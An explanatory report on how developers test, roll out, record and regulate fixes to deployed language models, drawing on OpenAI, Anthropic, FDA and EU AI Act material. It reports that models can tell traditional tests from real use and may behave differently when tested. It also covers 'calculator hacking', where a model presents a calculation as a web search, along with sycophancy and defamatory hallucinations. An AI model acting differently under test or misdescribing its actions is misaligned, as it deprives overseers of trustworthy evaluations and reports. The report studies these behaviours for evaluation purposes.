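Random inputs can miss damage that occurs only when users phrase things differently. *Alteron* (2026) describes a tool that alters test inputs in ways that shouldn't change a text classifier's decision, then compares how robust the old and new versions are to those changes. Across three successive updates, the tool flagged 16 regressions in 81 comparisons, and 11 were serious enough to block a release. Some of the regressions were in versions that had improved overall.

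Users also depend on behaviour they never asked for. For example, a company may rely on short, polite answers that its prompts don't request. *What Prompts Don't Say* (2025) compared successive versions of GPT-4o and Llama 3 on requirements that a prompt either stated or left out. After an update, compliance fell by more than 20% for 5.9% of requirements when the prompt left them out, almost twice the share when it stated them. The regression tests should therefore include ordinary prompts, with graders checking qualities such as length and tone.

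Small groups of users need separate tests. A language that 0.5% of users speak would contribute only about 50 inputs to a random test of 10,000, which could miss a damage rate of 5.8%. But checking many groups raises the chance of a false alarm. With 20 groups and a 5% false-alarm rate for each, the chance of at least one is 64%. Kübler and colleagues account for this by simulating how bad the worst result would look if the fix had done no damage. Their method works best when the damage is concentrated in one area, but pooling all the results works better for widespread damage.

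Random testing is impractical for finding rare, serious errors. Ruling out an error that occurs once in 100,000 conversations would take about 300,000 random conversations, so the developer has to test the kinds of conversations where the error is more likely. If a model gives a dangerous medicine dose in one of every 100 conversations about overdoses, testing 300 such conversations has a 95% chance of revealing the error.

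### Passing the test without losing the behaviour

A model can pass every test for the target error and still make it in use. This happened with the repaired models that Dubiński and colleagues tested, because the test prompts didn't resemble the bad training data. A model may also detect that it is being tested and behave differently.

Replaying real conversations reduces both problems. Williams and colleagues took recent ChatGPT conversations, removed the old model's last response and had the new model write its own. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2 classified 5.4% of real conversations, 5.1% of replayed ones and almost 100% of traditional tests as tests. The model can therefore tell traditional tests from real conversations when asked, but these figures don't measure how often it acts on the difference.

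When a behaviour's rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the replays predicted the direction correctly in 12 of 13 cases, compared with 7 of 13 for a set of difficult prompts that OpenAI already used. Overall, though, the replay forecasts for GPT-5.4 were no better than assuming every rate would stay the same, partly because many rates hardly changed.

The worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses a web browser as a calculator but presents this as a search. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, and the real rate was 35.2. As another no-change control, they used GPT-5.4 to replay its own conversations, and found that most of the error came from differences between the simulation and the real product. A developer should therefore measure the target error again after release, using the same grader.

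The replays by Williams and colleagues also excluded business customers, conversations with attachments and people who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve its models. OpenAI says the method can't be expected to measure behaviours that occur less than once in 200,000 messages. Developers without traffic of their own can replay public conversations. When OpenAI tried this with the WildChat collection, the average forecast was off by a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent ChatGPT data.

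### How repeated fixes wear out a test

A test's results become a little less trustworthy each time a developer uses them to choose between fixes. Suppose 20 versions of a fix would each correct 60% of target errors in real use. On a test of 50 failures, their scores would vary by chance, and the best version would score about 73% on average. The developer would pick that version and overestimate how many errors it would correct in real use.

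A test becomes even less reliable if the developer reads the questions the model failed and writes training examples to match. The model then learns the test, and its score is a poor measure of how it handles other cases of the same error. This can happen gradually across a team, even if nobody copies a question into the training data.

The developer should therefore not look at the final test until the fix is finished. If the same test will be used for ten releases, it helps to divide the 5% risk of a wrong conclusion by ten, which raises the number of undamaged inputs needed to rule out 0.1% damage from about 3,000 to 5,300. That correction stops working once the results influence later fixes, and the developer then needs new questions. Recent conversations are a good source because users keep producing them. Old tests remain useful because failing one still shows that something has broken.

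### Releasing in stages

Tests before release will miss some problems, so it makes sense to give the fix to a few users first. Anthropic learned this from three changes to its coding tool, Claude Code, in March and April 2026. None changed training data, but a data fix could go wrong in the same way. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, one change told the model to keep its responses short. Weeks of internal testing had found no regression. After users complained, Anthropic ran a broader set of tests while removing lines of the prompt one at a time, and one test showed a 3% drop. It withdrew the instruction four days after releasing it.

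The other two changes were a lower default setting for how long the model reasons and a bug that made it forget its earlier reasoning in sessions that had been idle for more than an hour. Because the three changes reached different users at different times, the complaints suggested a vague, general decline and were hard to distinguish from ordinary variation in feedback. Anthropic now plans gradual rollouts and soak periods, in which a change has to run for some time before it reaches more users. It also wants more of its staff to use the same version as the public. Releasing one fix at a time would make the cause of any new complaint easier to find.

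Releasing a fix to a small group of users can reveal obvious failures, but it is a poor way to measure subtle ones because users with the fix and users without it have different conversations. Detecting a rise in the error rate from 1% to 1.2% with 80% probability takes about 43,000 graded conversations in each group. People who volunteer for early access, as in the opt-in "alpha" phase that OpenAI proposed after the GPT-4o rollback, may also differ from other users.

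The developer has to keep the old version ready, together with its system prompt and filters, and should state in the plan what result would bring it back. In the 10,000-input example, going back would remove the 120 new errors but restore the 180 old ones. Yu and colleagues found that after a successful upgrade, returning to the older model can break far more answers than the upgrade did.

A developer could also keep both versions running and send the old one only the inputs that the new one is likely to get wrong because of the update. Sheng and Lu tested several signals for predicting which answers an update would break. The new model's confidence worked best for multiple-choice questions and simple mathematics, while comparing the two models' probabilities helped more often with harder mathematics and code. No signal was best for every update, so the developer would have to test the signals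 again for each fix.

### Who chooses which errors to fix?

Complaints are a poor guide to which errors matter most. Suppose one error affects 1,000 users and 10% of them report it, while another affects 20,000 users and 0.1% report it. The first produces 100 complaints and the second only 20, although the second affects 20 times as many people. Expert users can also make a stronger case. InfoQ (2026) describes how Stella Laurenzo documented the decline of Claude Code by analysing 6,852 session files and 234,760 tool calls, which few users could do.

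Paying customers may also have more influence. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed ChatGPT's older models from consumer accounts with no deprecation period (Willison, 2025). Its chief executive, Sam Altman, soon promised to bring GPT-4o back for paying users. OpenAI (2026) later attributed the decision to feedback from some of them, who liked the model and needed time to move their work. By early 2026, only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day, which Fortune (2026) estimated at about 100,000 people. OpenAI retired it from ChatGPT that February. The users who complained were attached to the model, but we can't tell from their feedback what other users wanted.

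The developer can correct for uneven complaints by grading a random sample of conversations and ranking errors by frequency and harm. The developer must still decide what counts as an error. Rosser and Lee's list of behaviours included liberal-leaning answers and presenting both sides of an issue. Some users would call either behaviour a fault, and others would object to its removal. Stronger refusals may protect the public but hinder a nurse who asks about overdoses.

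A developer can make such choices fairer by having people with different views label the examples and by testing matched prompts that differ only in the group or party they mention. If a fix changes the answers about one party but not the other, it has probably done more than correct an error. Statistical tests can't settle disagreements about the right answer, so in those cases the developer should record who made the decision and why.

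### Recording the change

A good record lets another person repeat the fix, undo it or work out why a later model has the same fault. This matters because a new model can start training before the developer finds the cause of a fault, as GPT-5.5 did before OpenAI traced its models' goblin habit to its data. A record of a data change should contain at least the following.

| Entry | What to record |
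|---|---|
| Reason | Target error, failure set, who reported it and who chose to fix it |
| Data | Versions before and after, with every example removed, relabelled, rewritten or added |
| Selection | Method that picked the examples, and how many a person checked |
| Training | Starting checkpoint, settings, random seed and code version |
| Tests | Limits set in advance, all versions tried, control results and known new errors |
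| Release | Exact model version, system prompt, filters, dates and conditions for a rollback |

A success on the first attempt is stronger evidence that a fix works than the best result from 20 attempts, so the record should list every version tried. If the developer has to delete personal data, the record can keep an identifier and the reason for removal instead of the text.

Customers can't see such records and often can't tell which model they are using. In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) scored nine model providers on how well they disclose changes made after release, and the average score was 44%. Six of the nine published safety comparisons between versions, but none let outsiders check that the model answering their requests was the one tested. Abraham and Bucknall propose that a provider should disclose or retest a change if it affects the model's capabilities, shifts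 its behaviour or replaces an important component. After the GPT-4o rollback, OpenAI promised to announce even subtle updates and to list their known limitations.

### Why business users want fixed versions

A company that builds a product on a language model tunes its prompts to the behavior of one version. *AI Assurance* (2026) points out that a single user query may pass through several model calls, such as a safety check, a search and a formatting step, and that the company has to test each one again when the model changes. If an update breaks 1% of inputs at each of five steps, and the failures are independent, almost 5% of queries will fail at one or more steps.

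Version pinning protects against unexpected changes. The company requests an exact version, such as "gpt-4o-2024-11-20", instead of a general name like "gpt-4o", which the provider can point to a newer model. *LLM Code Smells* (2026) recommends recording the exact version with each run and changing it only through a formal review. All nine providers in Abraham and Bucknall's study offered versioned names, but only two published a central list of which version each general name currently pointed to.

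But a pinned model doesn't receive fixes. For a minor error, the provider can offer the repaired model under a new name and let customers test it before they switch. For a dangerous error, waiting may do more harm than a sudden change. Microsoft normally retires models 18 months after launch but reserves the right to act faster if it finds a security or compliance problem.

Pinning also works only while the provider keeps the version running. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* promises at least 60 days' notice before retirement. OpenAI promises at least six months for generally available models and three for specialised ones, but may give only two weeks for previews. It makes exceptions for safety and compliance. Yet in October 2026, OpenAI gave three months' notice that it would shut down GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 for business developers, and one developer complained on its community forum that this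 was "without required notice".

When a provider shuts down a model, it also shuts down the models fine-tuned from it. A company that fixed an error by fine-tuning therefore has to check whether the replacement model makes the same error and, if so, fix it again. The company may need another provider for this, because OpenAI will stop accepting new self-serve fine-tuning jobs on 6 January 2027.

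## What do laws and regulators require when a deployed model is changed?

In the United States and the European Union, a company can usually retrain an ordinary chatbot and release the result without asking a regulator. Stricter rules apply to medical devices and, from 2027, to other AI systems that the EU classes as high-risk. Data-protection law applies to any model's false statements about people. California and the EU also have rules for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models.

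### Approving changes to medical devices in advance

Many medical devices need authorisation from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before they go on sale. The maker generally has to apply again before making a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, and retraining a diagnostic model can be such a change.

In December 2022, Congress gave makers an alternative, the predetermined change control plan. The maker describes its planned changes when it applies to sell the device, and the FDA reviews them together with the device. The maker can then make those changes later without a new application. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) divides a plan into three parts:

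- The description of modifications lists each planned change and the performance it should achieve.
- The modification protocol explains how the maker will collect data, retrain the model, test it and release the update.
- The impact assessment covers the benefits and risks of each change, both alone and in combination with the others.

The recommendations in the FDA's current version, from 2025, are not binding, but a maker must follow its own plan once the FDA has authorised it. Departing from the plan generally makes the device illegal to sell, and the FDA can have it seized.

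### One retraining, step by step

Suppose a company sells software that flags possible cancers for a family doctor from photographs of skin lesions. Its authorised plan allows retraining on new photographs from the same types of camera. The retrained model must have significantly higher sensitivity, the share of cancers it flags. Its specificity, the share of harmless lesions it leaves unflagged, may fall by no more than two percentage points.

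A year later, doctors report that the software misses cancers when the photograph contains a coloured patch. The company finds that patches appeared only beside harmless lesions in the training data, so the model learned to treat a patch as a sign that the lesion is harmless.

1. The company checks whether the plan covers the fix. Adding photographs of cancers with patches counts as retraining on new data. Adding software that paints over the patches would need a new application, because the plan does not mention it.
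2. It collects photographs from patients who represent the device's users in age, sex and ethnicity. It keeps the test photographs away from the developers, and most of them should come from clinics that supplied no training data. It must also confirm each diagnosis by the method in the plan. In one of the FDA's examples, a maker had to use a different method and therefore needed a new application.
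3. It retrains the model as the protocol describes.
4. It compares the retrained model with both the original version and the latest one. Here they are the same, because this is the first update.
5. If the model passes, the company updates the labelling, tells doctors what has changed and monitors the results. If it fails for a reason connected with the plan, the company records the failure and does not release the update.

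The test might produce these results:

| Test photographs | Right before | Right after | Newly wrong | Newly right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 cancers | 900 | 930 | 20 | 50 |
| 4,000 harmless lesions | 3,200 | 3,180 | 120 | 100 |

Sensitivity rises from 90% to 93%, and specificity falls from 80% to 79.5%, so the update passes. But it misses 20 cancers that the old version would have flagged, and nothing in the plan requires the company to count them. The result also doesn't show that the fix worked, since sensitivity could have risen only on photographs without patches. To find out, the company would have to separately test photographs of cancers with patches.

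The FDA does ask makers to look for damage outside the planned change. Tests should show that the device still meets specifications that the change wasn't meant to affect. *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) lists the same check in its summary of the current version. The FDA also suggests that makers consider how to keep a gain in sensitivity from reducing specificity too much. These checks can all rely on averages. The FDA comes closest to counting negative flips in an appendix, where it asks whether the maker will rerun earlier patients' data on the new model and report clinically meaningful differences.

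Comparing each update with the original version prevents a gradual decline. If the company compared each version only with the one before, ten updates could each pass while losing one point of specificity, for a total loss of ten points.

A predetermined change control plan (PCCP) helps only if it covers the kind of change the maker now needs. Most makers of AI devices don't use these plans, according to research by Patryk Dabek and colleagues described in RAPS's *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*. Those makers have to apply to the FDA again for each significant data fix.

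### High-risk systems in the EU

The EU AI Act classes a system as high-risk if it is used for certain purposes in areas such as hiring, education and law enforcement, or if it is a safety component of certain regulated products. The duties for these systems do not apply yet because technical standards and national arrangements for checking systems were late, according to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July. AKOS's *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a summary by the Slovenian regulator, gives 2 December 2027 as the new start date for uses such as hiring. The duties for safety components of regulated products start on 2 August 2028.

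Once the duties apply, three will matter most for training-data debugging. Article 10 requires training and test data to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. Accurate records can still fail this requirement if they are unrepresentative, as Koh and Liang's hospital data probably would have after the two researchers removed most of the children.

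Article 72 of the EU AI Act requires the provider of a system, usually its developer, to monitor the system's performance for as long as it is in use. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* notes that the European Commission no longer has to impose a standard monitoring plan but must publish guidance with a template by 2 September 2027. Under Article 20, a provider that has reason to think its system breaks the rules must immediately correct, disable, withdraw or recall it.

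The July amendment also makes it easier to check whether a fix harms a particular group. Developers often lack the data for this because EU law restricts the use of sensitive information such as ethnicity. The Act already let providers of high-risk systems use such data when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. The amendment extends this permission to companies that use high-risk systems and to the providers and users of other AI systems.

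The amendment also bans AI systems meant to generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of real people without their consent. The ban, which starts on 2 December 2026 according to AKOS, also covers systems that can foreseeably produce such material, unless the provider has taken reasonable precautions. The amendment's examples of precautions are data cleaning, refusal training and output filters, and providers should respond when users get around them. The precautions have to work, but the amendment doesn't require providers to measure what else they change.

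### When does a change need a new assessment?

Before selling a high-risk system, the provider must complete a conformity assessment, a formal check that the system meets the Act's requirements. The provider must repeat the assessment after a "substantial modification". This is a change that the provider did not plan for in the first assessment and that either affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose.

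Schnurr (2026), in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, shows how hard this test can be to apply. A retailer uses a system to rank job applicants and regularly retrains it on the last 12 months of applications. The data is the same kind as before, but the system's accuracy may shift between demographic groups. Whether this is routine maintenance or a substantial modification depends partly on what the first assessment covered, so a provider can avoid later assessments by describing its future changes broadly. For systems that keep learning in use, the Act explicitly exempts changes that the provider determined and documented in advance.

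When a changed product needs a new assessment, general EU guidance on product rules lets the company reuse earlier tests of anything the change did not affect. This works well for a machine with a new motor, but it is harder to apply to a retrained model, because the provider can't know which behaviour stayed the same without testing it.

The Commission has promised guidelines on substantial modification, according to the European Office of Cyprus' *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines*. Schnurr recommends that they list changes that do and don't count as substantial, as EU guidance on medical software already does. The paper names fine-tuning on different data, training on new human feedback and unlearning as changes that can alter a system's risks. It also includes changes to system prompts and output filters, so a provider can't assume that a quick repair avoids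 a new assessment.

A customer that substantially modifies a high-risk system becomes the provider of the modified version and takes on a provider's duties. A company can also become a provider without training anything, for example by building a tool that uses a general-purpose chatbot to filter job applications.

### Modifying somebody else's general-purpose model

The AI Act's rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. Among other duties, providers have to document how they trained a model and publish a summary of the training content. A company that fine-tunes another developer's model can become subject to these duties for its modification.

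Commission guidelines from July 2025 set out when this happens. As Schnurr explains, the modification has to change the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk significantly. The guidelines also give a rough threshold based on computing power:

compute used for the modification > ⅓ · compute used to train the original model

Few data fixes would come close to the threshold. Olmo 3's training after pretraining took about nine days out of 56, or 16%. A company that repeated all of it would probably still stay below the threshold, and a short repair requires far less training.

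The compute used to change a model is a poor guide to how widely the change affects it. Training on a few hundred bad examples can cause emergent misalignment while using a tiny fraction of the original compute. A threshold based on test results would catch such changes more reliably, but companies would have to run the tests before they knew whether the rules applied to them.

### False statements about people

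The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires companies to keep personal data accurate and to take every reasonable step to correct or erase inaccurate data without delay. People can demand that a company correct errors in their data and, in some circumstances, erase the data.

The Austrian privacy group noyb has filed two complaints that test how these rights apply to ChatGPT. The first, in 2024, concerned a wrong date of birth. heise online's *ChatGPT turns man into murderer* reports that OpenAI said it could not correct such data, only block certain prompts. Blocking can also hide true information about the same person or about others with the same name.

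The second complaint, which noyb (2025) filed with Norway's data-protection authority, concerned a far more harmful error. Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian man, asked ChatGPT who he was. According to Fortune (2025), it answered that he had murdered two of his sons, tried to murder a third and received a 21-year prison sentence. None of this had happened. The group asked the authority to fine OpenAI and order it to fine-tune the model to stop it producing such errors.

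OpenAI responded that the complaint concerned an earlier version of ChatGPT, and that it had since added web search. ChatGPT had stopped telling the false story, and noyb attributes this to the web search, according to heise online. The group suspects that the data behind the false statement is still in the training set. If so, the error could return whenever the model answers without searching.

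Neither complaint appears to have led to a published decision. Regulators can fine a company up to 4% of its worldwide annual turnover for a confirmed breach (Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, *OpenAI faces GDPR complaint over ChatGPT's defamatory AI hallucinations*).

Holmen's case shows why erasing training data, or having the model unlearn it, may not correct a false statement. Probably no document called him a murderer, so there may be no false record to delete. Erasing the accurate pages about him could make the model's answers worse by leaving it with less information. Adding correct examples or retrieving accurate pages makes more sense when a person wants an answer corrected, while erasure suits someone who wants the model to stop revealing true private information.

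The GDPR doesn't specify how developers should test a correction for side effects. But its duty of accuracy applies to everyone's personal data, so a fix that stopped a model from generating a false story about Holmen and made it generate one about someone else would create a new problem under the same law.

### Frontier models in California and the EU

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires frontier developers to publish a transparency report before deploying a new frontier model or a "substantially modified version" of an existing one, according to the California Legislature's analysis of the bill. The law firm ZwillGen says the report includes the model's release date, languages and intended uses. Large developers (annual revenue above $500 million) also have to summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and the role of outside evaluators. Steptoe's *California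 Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act* notes that developers may redact trade secrets and sensitive information.

The law doesn't define "substantially modified". It requires large developers to explain in their published safety frameworks how they decide whether a change qualifies. A developer can therefore choose a sensible test for its own models, but it can also choose one that few data changes would meet.

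Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) explains that the risk assessments can be narrow. A risk counts as catastrophic only if one incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. Examples include a model helping someone build a biological weapon or carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight. A change to a model's hacking skills, like the one Moonshot made to Kimi K3.1 Pro, could affect the assessment. The flattery in OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o probably would not, although the product had hundreds of millions of users.

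The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is voluntary, but companies can sign it to help show that they comply with the AI Act. Its safety chapter covers the most capable models. Signatories agree to update their risk report if they have reason to believe their earlier case for accepting the risks no longer holds, for example because further training has changed the model's capabilities. If the reason is a deliberate change to the model, they must finish the new assessment before releasing the changed model. Signatories therefore commit to more than SB 53 requires, which is mainly disclosure. But the code, like SB 53, is mostly about large-scale harm, so a developer could comply without finding out how many ordinary answers a fix had broken.

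### Slow fixes and overlooked damage

Rules that require a new review after every change could delay urgent fixes. Suppose a hospital's AI system makes 20 dangerous mistakes a month, and a data fix would prevent 15 of them. If the review takes four months, the system will make 60 mistakes that the fix would have prevented, unless the hospital stops using it or finds another safeguard. The AI Act lets a provider disable a faulty system immediately, but patients then lose any benefit it provided.

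Schnurr warns that a broad definition of substantial modification would discourage companies from improving their systems, and recommends excluding routine changes. Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft were among the companies that supported or contributed to the project behind the paper. They have an interest in lighter rules, though the paper states that its views are the author's own.

The paper also illustrates the opposite risk with a fictional hospital. One AI system there estimates how risky an operation is for each patient. A second system monitors patients afterwards and waits longer to raise the alarm for those with low risk scores. The maker of the first system retrains it on more patients, which makes it more accurate for the elderly. The update follows a plan made in advance, so it probably needs no new assessment. But the second system's maker tested that system with the old scores,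 so with the new ones it may miss patients whose condition is getting worse. Testing the retrained system alone would not reveal this problem.

Small changes can also add up to a large one. Schnurr suggests that regulators could periodically check whether a series of minor updates amounts to a substantial modification, but acknowledges that this would add to companies' work. The FDA's comparison with the original version already serves a similar purpose.

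Regulators can also let companies deploy a fix first and check the result afterwards. The US road-safety regulator is now doing this with Waymo's school-bus update. This avoids delay, but the public bears the risk if the fix fails.

For medical devices and high-risk systems, planning changes in advance is a reasonable compromise between speed and safety. It works best for foreseeable changes, such as retraining on more data of the same kind. For general-purpose models, overlooked damage seems the bigger danger, because most data fixes fall below the thresholds for review and can reach millions of users within days.

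None of these rules sets a limit on the negative flip rate or requires developers to report it. The FDA comes closest to requiring tests for side effects, because a device maker must carry out the checks in its authorised plan. Under the AI Act, a new assessment could reveal damage that affects a high-risk system's compliance, but only if the provider or regulator first recognises the change as substantial. A device maker that already runs the old and new versions on the same test cases could count the flips with little extra work.
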